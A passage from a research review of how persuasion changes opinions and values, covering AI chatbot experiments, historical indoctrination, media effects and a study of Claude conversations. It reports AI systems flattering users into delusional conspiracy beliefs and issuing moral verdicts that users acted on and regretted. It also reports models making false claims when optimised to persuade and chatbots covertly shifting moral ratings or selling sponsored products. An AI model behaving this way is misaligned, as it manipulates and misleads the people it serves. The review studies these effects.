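Experimenters have mostly tested two other parts of her argument. She assumed that a brief talk with a stranger changes little, and she guessed that persuading most people would depend more on standard tactics, rhetorical flourish, and faked empathy or group membership than on careful argument.

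### On the doorstep

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) argues that the best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in a general election is zero. Kalla and Broockman averaged the results of 40 field experiments, which reach voters in their ordinary lives, and then ran nine of their own, which increased the evidence on personal contact tenfold. The average effect was zero in both sets. By the time of a general election, most voters know each candidate's party and have heard from both sides many times, so one more visit from a campaign probably adds little.

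Other doorstep conversations have worked. In *Durably reducing transphobia*, a 2016 experiment by the same two political scientists, canvassers in South Florida encouraged people to take the perspective of others. A single conversation of about ten minutes markedly reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. About one voter in ten changed their attitude, according to PBS's *Brief, face-to-face canvassing reduces transgender prejudice, study says* (2016).

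The effects of this method, known as deep canvassing, lasted less well in *Can deep canvassing promote anti-carceral attitudes?*, a field experiment on support for sending fewer people to jail. Support was higher a week after the conversation, but the effect had limited durability after people encountered an opposing message, and after six months.

### Ten minutes with a chatbot

Belief in conspiracy theories has a reputation for resisting evidence, so it is a hard test of whether a short conversation can change someone's mind. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why. In the first of two main studies, they randomly assigned 60% of the believers to three rounds of conversation with the language model GPT-4 Turbo, which had instructions to argue against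 that theory. The other 40% talked with it about a neutral topic. All participants knew they were talking to a machine, and the conversations lasted 8.4 minutes on average.

Belief, rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), fell by 16.8 points more among those who had argued with the model than among the others. More than a quarter of those who had argued with it ended up below the midpoint, compared with 2% of the others. In a second, larger study, the difference was 12.3 points.

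The effect was smaller when the theory mattered more to the believer. Among people who rated it most important to their worldview, the difference was 5.8 points, with a margin of error from almost zero to 11. This fits the conjecture that deeper commitments change less, though a belief about who killed a president can be important to someone without being one of their values. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, report that similar conversations also weaken beliefs rooted in centuries of prejudice.

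Chatbots have also moved voters, although campaign contact had no average effect on them. According to Scientific American, Lin and colleagues had more than 2,000 American adults rate their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump from 0 to 100 before and after talking with a chatbot that argued for one of the two. Likely Trump voters who spent about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved 3.9 points towards her. That is roughly four times the average effect of the political advertisements that researchers tested in 2016 and 2020, according to *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025). PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports similar results from trials in Canada and Poland.

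These results conflict less with Kalla and Broockman's than they seem to. Someone who moves from 10 to 14 on a 100-point scale still votes for Trump, and no rival campaign was competing with the chatbot during those six minutes.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used by far the largest sample. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a policy statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Models simply told to be persuasive moved opinion by 8.3 points relative to a control group. The researchers estimate that combining the best model, training and instructions would raise the effect to 15.9 points, and to 26.5 among people who initially disagreed.

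Conversation itself seems to make models more persuasive. In the same experiments, talking with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message that a model had written. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one. The British experiments had a very large sample and fairly long conversations, so their result probably deserves more weight.

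### Against champions

Barnes treated what the most charismatic humans could achieve, given plenty of time with their target, as a lower bound on what persuasion can achieve. Some AI systems have now beaten very good human persuaders in short conversations. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which 6,923 people talked by text with either a person or an AI system, without being told which. The first three experiments used ten British policy questions. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved opinion, compared with a non-political chat.

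| Persuader | Preparation | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| 87 of the best laypeople from a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | Chose the issues and spent about 8 paid hours on research | 8.3 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
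| AI systems | None | About 13 |

To motivate the experts, the researchers offered the best persuaders prizes of up to £1,000 and paid the debaters and tournament winners a bonus for each conversation based on how they compared with AI. The coaching tool let debaters practise against the system that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. After using it, they made more factual claims, but their gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. None of the human persuaders in the first two experiments reliably did better than the AI average.

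Among people who opposed a policy beforehand, 48% supported it after talking with an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a person. That is a high rate for conversations with a median length of 14 minutes. It also depends on the choice of issues, because the debaters had picked the ones they expected to argue most persuasively, and these issues are central to few people's lives.

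### Facts, true or false

The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues count against Barnes's guess about technique. The researchers gave the models eight sets of instructions. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points. Instructions to reframe an issue in moral terms, or to imitate deep canvassing, did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Giving the model information about the user, or training it on such information, added less than half a point on average and never more than one.

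The later experiments with debaters suggest that the AI systems were more persuasive because they produced more text. A debater typically took 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI systems produced 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the systems to human speed and length, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims per conversation also fell, from about 37 to about 12. Across all the human and AI conditions, the number of such claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

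The total number of claims predicted the effect better than the number of accurate ones, so this persuasion seems further from legitimate value change than changing one's mind after hearing many facts would be. Participants were also very poor at noticing errors. The share of false claims they heard had almost no bearing on whether they thought their partner had lied, and false claims were as strongly associated with a feeling of having learned a lot as true ones were. A person's sense of having learned something is therefore weak evidence that the persuasion was honest.

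Models also become less accurate when developers aim for persuasion. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 62% of one GPT-4o version's claims were accurate when they told it to persuade people with information, compared with 78% under other instructions. The falsehoods may only be a by-product, because another model told to make things up became less accurate but no more persuasive. Still, the researchers cite a 2026 experiment in which language models convinced people to believe conspiracy theories, so the method used to talk believers out of these theories also works to talk people into them.

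Christiano's example of a goal that is easy to pursue by trial and error was getting Bob to vote for Alice. The 2025 experiments included something very similar. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's opinion. At every turn, a chatbot wrote at least a dozen replies and sent the one the reward model scored highest. This added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of open models, which anyone can download and alter. The effect of one small open model rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching that of a much larger commercial system.

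Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points from the same procedure. A tenfold increase in a model's training computation was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. These gains are modest, but Barnes had calculated that $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute conversations, over 500 times as many as this reward model learned from. We can't infer from the smaller experiment how much training on that many conversations would add.

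### Action without a change of mind

Someone may be able to direct what people do without changing what they want. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had language models ask 14,779 British adults to support one of eight real petitions, on subjects from nuclear disarmament to animal welfare. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. Conversations of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second.

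The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways of changing opinions but the worst of eight strategies for getting people to sign. Opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. The researchers found no correlation between the effects on opinions and on signatures, but they had only 15 conditions to compare in one study and 8 in the other, so they could have missed a moderate correlation.

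The pattern makes sense if much of the effect on behaviour came from prompting people to act on views they already held. In that case an assistant could greatly increase political activity without changing people's values. It could also do this selectively, by reminding only one party's supporters to vote.

In the final experiment in the series with the debaters, each participant had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Hackenburg and colleagues hired 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI system increased it by 21 pence.

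Consumer choices are also easy to sway. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested whether chatbots could sell a sponsored book from among five. After talking with a chatbot that tried to persuade them, 61% of people chose the sponsored book, compared with the 20% expected from random choice. In the least persuasive of the five conditions, 22% chose it.

Choosing one book over another has little to do with anyone's values, and even purchases that seem to express a value may not reflect one. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026) describes an experiment with 576 Americans in which people who talked with an animated AI character chose more sustainable products immediately afterwards than people who had a similar conversation in text, or none. The paper raises the possibility that such a conversation affects later choices on the same task more than it changes people's broader environmental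 beliefs.

### What remains after ten months

How malleable people are depends partly on how long changes to their minds last, but most experiments have followed participants for only a few weeks, if at all. Hackenburg and colleagues did the longest follow-up of AI persuasion, contacting their participants again in September 2026.

| Experiment | Effect straight afterwards | Effect later |
|---|---|---|
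| Costello and colleagues, conspiracy beliefs | 16.8 points | No significant fading after two months |
| Lin and colleagues, choice of candidate | 3.9 points among likely Trump voters | About a third of the shifts left after some weeks |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), policy opinions | Varied by model | 36% to 42% left after one month (GPT-4o) |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), policy opinions, AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after five to ten months |
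| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), policy opinions, people | 7.3 points | Too small to detect after five to ten months |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), donations, AI | 21 pence in the pound | Too small to detect after about four and a half months |

The conspiracy result stands out, possibly because a person who learns that a piece of evidence is false has no reason to forget it, while friends, newspapers and party loyalty keep pulling an opinion about taxes back to where it was. If so, factual corrections may last longer than changes in preference, which would help anyone hoping to correct a deceived public. But Costello and colleagues stopped measuring after two months, so the two kinds of change may differ less than the table suggests.

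Most of the change in people's political opinions seems to fade quickly, and the rest slowly. If 60% of the remaining change had faded every month, practically none would have been left at the ten-month follow-up, but about a seventh of the original change remained. This comparison is rough because the experiments used different models and questions. The estimate of 1.9 points remaining is also uncertain, with a margin of error from 0.4 to 3.3.

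Some of the initial 12.9 points may not have been persuasion. People who have just spent a quarter of an hour with a persuader may report more agreement than they feel, out of politeness or because they guess what the researchers want. Hackenburg and colleagues reply that effects lasting for months are hard to explain this way. That is a good answer for the part of the effect that lasted, but misreporting could still explain the part that faded.

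Fading matters much less if the persuader comes back. Suppose each conversation moves someone by 13 points and 40% of any change survives a month. With one conversation a month, the total shift from the person's original opinion would level off at nearly 22 points just after each conversation, fading to nearly 9 before the next. Barnes made the same point about trust, which an AI system can renew before it wears off. Real people probably respond less to the fifth conversation than to the first, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect, which matters more for a daily assistant than the effect of any single chat.

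### From opinions towards values

Opinions about policy can change while the values behind them stay the same. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tried to measure something closer to values. They recruited 53 people, with an average age of 23, at the University of Hong Kong and asked them to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. Each person then discussed four of the cases with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their rating, and four with a chatbot that kept to non-moral subjects.

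The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency when a rating was above the midpoint of 5 and for strictness when it was below. On average, strict ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 right after the conversation and to 6.8 two weeks later, while lenient ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Ratings of the cases people discussed with the neutral chatbot hardly changed.

A weakness of this design is that the chatbot always pushed people towards the middle, where their ratings would drift anyway, because extreme answers tend to be less extreme when people are asked again. Comparing the other cases with the neutral ones does not fully remove this problem, because the neutral cases started near the middle on average. Teng and colleagues say that further analyses rule this explanation out. A version in which the chatbot sometimes pushed people towards the extremes would be much more convincing.

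Two of the paper's other claims go further than its results. It describes the effect as growing over the two weeks, but the change between the two later ratings was not statistically significant. It also infers that people were unaware of the influence because they rated both chatbots equally likeable and convincing, but those ratings are very indirect evidence of what people noticed. The chatbot had little consistent effect on how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoers.

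Above all, a verdict on a case is different from a value. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's survey, for instance, measures values by asking people how important broad goals such as security, tradition or independence are as guiding principles in their lives. Someone could judge the manager less harshly after hearing that nobody else had applied for the job, and still care as much about fairness.

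Influence can also work without any argument. Teng and colleagues cite an experiment in which biased AI writing assistants shifted users' attitudes on social issues, even though the researchers had warned them about the bias. People who write with such a tool may adopt the opinions in the text because they regard it as partly their own. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite evidence that ordinary political conversations with chatbots can shift people's views even when nobody has told the chatbot to persuade. Both findings concern attitudes, but they are more relevant to the fishing town than a debate is, because the town's assistants would seldom need to argue for serial dramas if they could finish people's sentences.

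### One persuader, one conversation

Nearly all these experiments paid people for their attention. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long, fact-filled political conversations with a machine in their free time. That reluctance may limit persuasion more than the persuader's skill does. The limit is weaker for an AI companion or assistant, because people already want to talk with it about other things.

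The participants also had little reason to feel threatened, whereas Barnes's evolutionary argument concerns persuaders whom people distrust. Distrust does seem to make people harder to persuade. Costello and colleagues found larger effects among people who trusted AI and institutions more. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less persuasive at correcting people's misconceptions about economics when they thought it politically biased. But Hackenburg and colleagues note that merely labelling messages as AI-generated has not reduced their effect.

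In most of these experiments, only one side tries to persuade people. In elections the sides compete, which may partly explain why campaign contact has no average effect. The jail experiment, in which the other side made its case later, suggests that rivals can undo some of what a persuader achieves. A future in which many competing assistants influence people might therefore leave their views about where they started. If one assistant has no serious rival, the uncontested conversations in the laboratory are the better guide.

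The experiments also don't give people time to form a relationship with the persuader. Most persuaders were strangers who would never speak to the person again. *Talk2AI* (2026) gave people the most time. It had them discuss a single topic, such as climate change or maths anxiety, with the same model over four weeks, and collected more than 30,000 conversational turns. Barnes's companion has months, a bond with the user and no limit on subject.

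Barnes's premise therefore still holds in a weaker form. A stranger can shift people's stated views on a policy by a tenth of the scale or more in fifteen minutes. That is more than she seems to have expected, but most of the shift disappears within a year. She claimed only that brief contact with an untrusted party would rarely change people's actions in important ways. Signing a petition and giving away part of a £1 bonus are real actions, but they take little effort or money.

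Researchers mostly cannot run deliberate experiments on changing deep values. A proper trial would recruit thousands of people, perhaps in childhood, and spend years trying to make half of them care less about freedom or their families. No ethics committee would approve it, and the results would come too late for most of the decisions that depend on them.

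## Observation of societies and of deployed AI systems

Governments, broadcasters and software companies can spend years shaping what people want without an ethics committee's approval. Sometimes their influence reaches one group but misses a very similar one, for reasons that have little to do with what either group thinks. Researchers call this a natural experiment, and they can compare the two groups to estimate the effects of years of pressure, which a fifteen-minute experiment cannot show.

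### A new politics course

Between 2004 and 2010, nearly every Chinese province replaced its high-school politics textbooks. The Ministry of Education wanted schools to give students "a correct value system", and the new books presented officials as bound by law, China as a socialist democracy and unregulated markets as risky. Provinces switched in different years, and each switch applied only to students starting high school. Two students from the same province who started a year apart could therefore have studied different books.

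For *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017), Cantoni, Chen and colleagues surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University. They adjusted for average differences between provinces and between year groups, and attributed only the remaining difference to the new textbooks. Students who had used the new books trusted officials more, considered China more democratic, and were more sceptical of unconstrained democracy and free markets. These attitudes shifted by about 10% to 20% of a standard deviation, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to between the 54th and 58th.

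Cantoni and colleagues also calculated persuasion rates. A persuasion rate is the share of people who adopt a view because of some influence, among those who would not have held it otherwise. The median rate across all questions was 8%, and the rate was above 20% for more than a quarter of them.

Other attitudes hardly changed. The government wanted students to feel part of a nation that includes all its ethnic groups, and to care more about the environment. The effect on national identity was too small to distinguish from chance, and views on the environment shifted slightly away from the government's aim, perhaps because students saw environmental protection as a threat to economic growth.

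Much of the change was in beliefs, which can shift while values stay the same. Students of the new course thought bribery was less common and officials less selfish, and they knew more about village elections. The word "election" appears 120 times in the new textbooks and twice in the old ones. Scepticism about democracy and markets is closer to a change of values, but it could also come from beliefs about how well these systems work. Investment was the only surveyed behaviour that clearly changed, with students of the new course buying fewer stocks and bonds.

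Students at an elite university probably learned their textbooks unusually well, which would exaggerate the effect. Cantoni and colleagues reply that Peking University also attracts some of the country's most liberal students, who should be harder to persuade. To check whether the people who answered the online survey were unusual, they later gave a paper version to 347 students who had ignored it. Of the 12 effects they measured, 8 were in the same direction as before.

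The effects were about as large among students who had left school a few years earlier as among those who had left recently. But all of them still lived under the government that had commissioned the books, so the survey can't show whether their views would outlast that government.

### When the regime is gone

Two German regimes tried to shape people's outlook and then collapsed. Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, used surveys from 1996 and 2006 to compare Germans born in different decades. They classed respondents as committed antisemites if they chose one of the two most hostile answers on a seven-point scale for each of three questions about Jews, such as whether Jews were partly responsible for their own persecution.

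About 10% of people born in the 1930s met this definition, more than double the share among people born in the 1920s or the 1940s. After adjusting for education and other differences, Voigtländer and Voth found that people born in the 1930s were 5.8 percentage points more likely to meet it than everyone else, whose rate was 3.6%. People born in the 1930s were between 6 and 15 years old when the war ended, and the difference was still there more than fifty years later.

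On a broader measure that combines seven questions, people born in the 1930s scored on average 0.35 points higher on the seven-point scale. So a regime that used its whole school system to teach racial hatred had a modest lasting effect on the average but increased the share of fanatics by a much larger proportion. About nine in ten of the people it had taught as children did not hold the most extreme views in old age.

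Nazi indoctrination worked best where antisemitism was already common. The increase in antisemitism among Germans born in the 1930s was much larger in districts that had voted for antisemitic parties between 1890 and 1912. Local differences in radio ownership, cinema seats and Nazi party membership had no detectable effect on how antisemitic this generation became. Voigtländer and Voth conclude that schools and youth organisations were mainly responsible. That is plausible but hard to prove, because every German child went through them, leaving no comparison group of the same age. These children also lived through bombing and defeat during those years, but those experiences don't obviously explain why the increase was largest where antisemitic parties had been popular before 1914.

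East Germany is a test case involving values that many decent people hold. After reunification in 1990, East Germans favoured redistribution and state intervention more than West Germans did, even allowing for their economic interests. Alesina and Fuchs Schuendeln (2005), in *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, found that the difference was largest among older people, who had lived under communism longest. They also found that the gap was narrowing, and estimated that it would close in one to two generations.

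This estimate now looks too optimistic. It relied on the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey that in 1997 and 2002 asked who should provide financial security for people who are old, sick, unemployed or otherwise in need. In 1997, East Germans were 15 to 18 percentage points more likely to name the state. The gap narrowed by about 4 to 6 points over the next five years. By 2017, when the survey repeated the questions, it had narrowed significantly further only for unemployment. At the pace seen between 2002 and 2017, the gap over support for the sick would take another 98 years to close. That figure is not a forecast, but it shows how much the original estimate depended on the faster narrowing between 1997 and 2002.

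Most of the later narrowing came from younger people replacing older ones, while individuals on average barely changed. Young people born after reunification to East German parents still favoured a larger role for the state, wherever in Germany they lived.

Communist persuasion may not have caused all of this gap. East and West had differed somewhat before Germany was divided, many people who disliked communism left before 1961, and high unemployment in the East after reunification explains part of the gap. The best evidence that living under the regime mattered is that the effect is larger among people who lived under it longer. But someone who relied on the state for a pension for forty years may prefer that arrangement because it is familiar, not because propaganda persuaded her.

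### Television and feeds

Adults who choose what to watch face much weaker pressure than children in a dictatorship's schools. The conservative Fox News Channel started in October 1996, but neighbouring American towns with similar voters got it years apart, partly because their cable companies signed contracts at different times.

DellaVigna and Kaplan, in *The Fox News Effect*, compared voting in 9,256 towns. Between the 1996 and 2000 presidential elections, the Republican share of the vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns that had Fox News than in otherwise similar towns without it. The two groups of towns had shown no such difference before the channel existed. The effect amounted to about 200,000 votes nationwide, which was probably enough to decide the very close 2000 election.

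Only some people in those towns watched the channel, so the effect on viewers was larger. Fox News persuaded 3% to 8% of its non-Republican viewers to vote Republican, counting everyone who remembered watching in the past week as a viewer. The figure is 11% to 28% if only people who recorded at least half an hour of viewing in a diary count. Part of the effect came from people who otherwise would not have voted, so some of these voters may have been acting on views they already held. The effect was smaller in towns with more cable channels, which fits the idea that competition limits any one source's influence.

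The effect had not faded by 2004. Martin and Yurukoglu (2017) confirmed its approximate size in 2000 with different data and found that it grew up to 2008, as more people watched and the channel moved further to the right. Campaign visits and advertisements have no average effect on American general elections, so watching a channel every evening appears to change votes in a way that a burst of campaigning does not. Because the broadcasts never stopped, we can't tell from the election results whether the effect would last without them.

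Martin and Yurukoglu also estimate that a much more centrist Fox News would have attracted more viewers. If so, the channel's influence was not simply a by-product of trying to attract viewers.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, fears a different kind of influence, one that nobody intends. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), he argued that an algorithm rewarded for clicks can succeed either by learning what people like or by changing them until their clicks are easier to predict. He suggested that people with extreme political views are more predictable, so such an algorithm would tend to make users more extreme. The toy model of Bob and his conspiracy videos shows that this could happen if an algorithm plans far enough ahead, but not that any existing feed works this way.

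Some of the best recent evidence on feeds comes from an experiment on X, formerly Twitter. In 2023, researchers randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks (Science Media Centre Spain, *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions*, 2026). Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) report in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* that switching the algorithm on made users 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as crime and immigration. It also made them 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.

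Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect in the other direction. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this to the accounts users followed while it was on. The algorithm favoured conservative posts, and users began to follow conservative activists. Users kept following these activists after the algorithm was switched off, so their chronological feeds included the activists' posts.

This casts doubt on an earlier, more reassuring result. A study conducted with Meta during the 2020 American election found that turning off Facebook's algorithm had no measurable effect on political attitudes, as Costa recounts in an article for Bocconi University. But if an algorithm's effects survive its removal, Facebook's could have changed people's attitudes years earlier.

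The seven-week experiment on X had no detectable effect on which party people identified with. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests in its summary that deeper political identities may take much longer than a few weeks to shift. They may also be harder to shift however long the exposure, and an experiment this short cannot distinguish between these explanations.

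This evidence shows that a feed can change opinions and leave lasting traces, which Russell's argument requires, but it does little to confirm his claim. The effects on X concern what users think and whom they follow, and people can become more conservative without becoming more predictable. His mechanism would also push each user towards the views that make their clicks most predictable, so some should move left and others right. The average shift to the right on X could equally come from an algorithm that promotes whatever gets reactions, or from someone's decision about what to promote. A direct test would assign people to different feeds for a year and then compare how well the same software predicts each group's next clicks.

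### Values that stay put

Some evidence suggests that adults' values are hard to change. When researchers survey the same people again after several years, they generally find much the same priorities, so someone who cared more than most about tradition or security usually still does. In twin studies, identical twins resemble each other politically more than fraternal twins do. Researchers typically attribute roughly a third to a half of the variation in political attitudes to genetic differences, and less of the variation in party loyalty.

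These findings are less reassuring about an influenced future than they first appear, because repeated surveys and twin studies both measure how people differ from one another and can miss a change that affects everybody. Suppose an AI assistant lowered every citizen's interest in self-government by two points on a ten-point scale. The people who had cared most would still care most, so correlating their answers from before and after the change would show perfect stability. Identical twins would also be as alike as before. Height is highly heritable, yet populations have grown much taller as diets improved. If the same AI tutor brought up every child, heritability might even rise, because upbringing would no longer account for much of the difference between people.

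Culture can also resist change for centuries. *Hatred transformed* (Voigtländer and Voth) reports that German towns where mobs attacked Jews in 1350, during the Black Death, were more antisemitic than other German towns in the 1920s and 1930s. It also cites evidence that people in parts of Africa affected by the slave trade trust each other less today. Parents seem to play a part in this persistence, since *(Re-) Shaping Hatred* (Voigtländer and Voth 2012) reports evidence that antisemitic attitudes pass from parent to child.

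Governments that push against an existing culture can fail badly. Cantoni and colleagues cite research showing that attempts to assimilate German-Americans in the early twentieth century backfired. Similarly, Voigtländer and Voth found that Nazi teaching was much less effective in districts with little history of antisemitic voting. Strong local values apparently gave those districts some protection, while old prejudice made the teaching more effective elsewhere.

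This suggests that it is easier to strengthen a want people already have than to give them a new one. A company that wants customers to care more about comfort therefore has an easier task than a government that wants people to care about wetlands. If so, outside influence is also more likely to exaggerate familiar values than to produce sudden, bizarre ones. That would limit the damage unless the exaggeration went on for generations, because in the calculations for the town with four goods, gradually neglecting two of them did much less harm than forgetting them entirely.

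### A week of conversations with Claude

AI assistants have not been widely used for long enough for a generation to have grown up with them, but their makers can observe how people use them. *Who's in Charge?*, a study led by the AI company Anthropic, used software to analyse 1.5 million conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. The software searched for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement with Claude's, or lead the user to hand over decisions that ought to reflect the user's own values. It rated each risk as none, mild, moderate or severe.

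A severe risk of distorted beliefs, such as Claude confirming a user's delusion, was rare, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe risks to value judgements and to actions were rarer, but each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. About 1 conversation in 300 involved a user in a severely vulnerable state, such as an acute crisis.

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of all use. The overall average is therefore a poor guide to the risk for people who use an assistant mainly to discuss their marriage.

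Flattery was the most common way conversations risked distorting beliefs. Claude seldom invented facts. More often, a user offered a suspicion, Claude agreed emphatically, and the user built a larger theory on the agreement. In some conversations this went on for dozens of exchanges, until the user believed that relatives, colleagues and intelligence agencies were conspiring against them. In others, Claude agreed with users who claimed to be prophets or divine beings.

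In the conversations about values, users asked whether they had behaved badly or whether a partner was manipulative, and Claude gave a verdict instead of helping them work out what they themselves thought. Users nearly always asked for these verdicts and rarely disputed them. Some also asked Claude to word their messages to a partner or an ex, and sent what it wrote.

The researchers then looked for signs of actual harm. They found signs of harm involving beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and involving actions in 0.018%. Some users had ended relationships or lost money because of a theory that Claude had endorsed, and most of these users still believed it. Others regretted sending a message that Claude had drafted, and a recurring complaint was "it wasn't me".

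They found no conversation in which a user's value judgements had demonstrably become inauthentic. This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because the method depends on users expressing regret or recognising the harm in the same conversation. Someone whose values have really changed would have nothing to regret, and anyone who came to regret it years later would be unlikely to return to the old conversation to say so.

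The study's figures are approximate for several other reasons. Claude did the rating, and its ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. Severe cases are so rare that even occasional errors matter a great deal. If Claude wrongly rated 1 harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, that alone would produce a rate of 0.05%. The study could also undercount, because a first round of screening discarded about a tenth of the conversations that carried at least a moderate risk or a related warning sign.

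Even very low rates produce many cases when a chatbot is widely used. ChatGPT alone had more than 800 million weekly users when the study appeared. If people have 100 million conversations a day with a chatbot and Claude's rates apply, about 76,000 of those conversations carry a severe risk of distorted beliefs. The risk was higher when users were vulnerable, dependent on Claude or emotionally attached to it, so a small group of people probably has many such conversations while most people have none.

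Attachment is the closest thing in these data to the AI companion that Barnes worried about. The researchers examined 4,150 conversations with at least moderate signs of it. People most often treated Claude as a substitute therapist or a romantic partner. In one group of conversations, users had given the AI a name, an anniversary and a shared history, and over half of them said explicitly that the relationship was real and not role-play. Companion apps presumably attract more people who want such a relationship than Claude does, since Claude is a general-purpose assistant. But attachment alone doesn't show that anyone's opinions or values have changed, and a study of single conversations could not detect a slow change.

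In feedback data, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with at least a moderate risk of disempowering them. They also did so where their beliefs had apparently become distorted, but much less often where they had acted on advice and regretted it. Training an assistant on such ratings could therefore encourage flattery. The researchers used 360 prompts that invited bad behaviour to test one program that Anthropic uses to score possible replies in training. Choosing its highest-scored replies made little difference to the rate of disempowering ones. That is better than raw user ratings would suggest, but it also means this part of the training did little to correct the problem.

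Moderate and severe risks became more common in the feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The rate also rose within sensitive subjects, so more discussion of those subjects does not fully explain the increase. Users may have grown more willing to confide in Claude, newer models may have behaved differently, or different kinds of people may have started to leave feedback, but the data cannot separate these explanations.

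### What reversed and what did not

The table sets out what each kind of influence moved and what happened when it stopped.

| Influence | What moved | What did not clearly move | After the pressure ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| New politics course in China | Trust in officials, views on democracy and markets | National identity, concern for the environment | Lasted for a few years after school, under the same government |
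| Nazi schooling and youth groups | Hostility to Jews | Most children did not become committed antisemites | Still visible after more than fifty years |
| Life under East German communism | Support for state provision | Not measured | Gap narrowed, then mostly stalled |
| Fox News | Votes and turnout | Not measured | It never ended, and the effect grew |
| X's feed algorithm | Opinions on current issues | Party identification | No comparable shift back |
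| Conversations with Claude | Some users' beliefs and actions | No detected change in value judgements | Unknown |

Attitudes towards particular groups, officials and policies changed most readily. Broader commitments changed less, though the evidence for this comes from one textbook reform and one seven-week experiment. None of the studies measured what the fishing town lost, such as the wish to govern oneself or to do skilled work. Of the attitudes measured, hostility to Jews comes closest to a deep value, because it concerns who deserves equal treatment. It also shows that a change in even a minority of people can matter enormously if the value protects others from harm.

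Historians and economists also tend to study influence that worked, or that powerful governments tried hard to exert, so the table probably makes people look more malleable than they usually are.

Political opinions that shifted during a 15-minute conversation with a chatbot had mostly shifted back within a year, while these longer influences often had lasting effects. This may be because children are easier to shape permanently, but the findings on adult X users suggest another reason, that sustained influence can change a person's surroundings as well as the person. These users had changed whom they listened to, so they read less that might have moved them back towards their old opinions. East German children grew up with parents whose views had formed under the old system.

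Recovery, where it happened, came largely from younger people replacing older ones. Germans born after the war were far less antisemitic than those born in the 1930s, mostly because they had different teachers and a different government. The later convergence between East and West also depended on this replacement. This kind of recovery requires the next generation to grow up under a different influence, which children would not have if their parents and teachers all relied on the same AI system.

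## Scenarios that combine the two factors

If a whole generation learns its values from one AI system, the damage depends on how much of the world that generation controls, how well it uses its share, and how well it would otherwise have used it. A small model with invented numbers can illustrate how these three quantities combine.

Let m be the share of all resources controlled by people whose values have been changed from outside. Let r be the value these people get from each unit of resources, on a scale where the best possible use is worth 1. Let h be the value per unit they would have got without that influence. Everyone else gets h per unit either way. On a linear view, influence changes the value of the future from h to (1 − m)h + mr, so the loss is m(h − r).

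| m | r | Loss if h = 1 | Loss if h = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.02 | None (a gain of 0.16) |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.095 | None (a gain of 0.76) |
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.198 | 0.018 |
| 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.086 |

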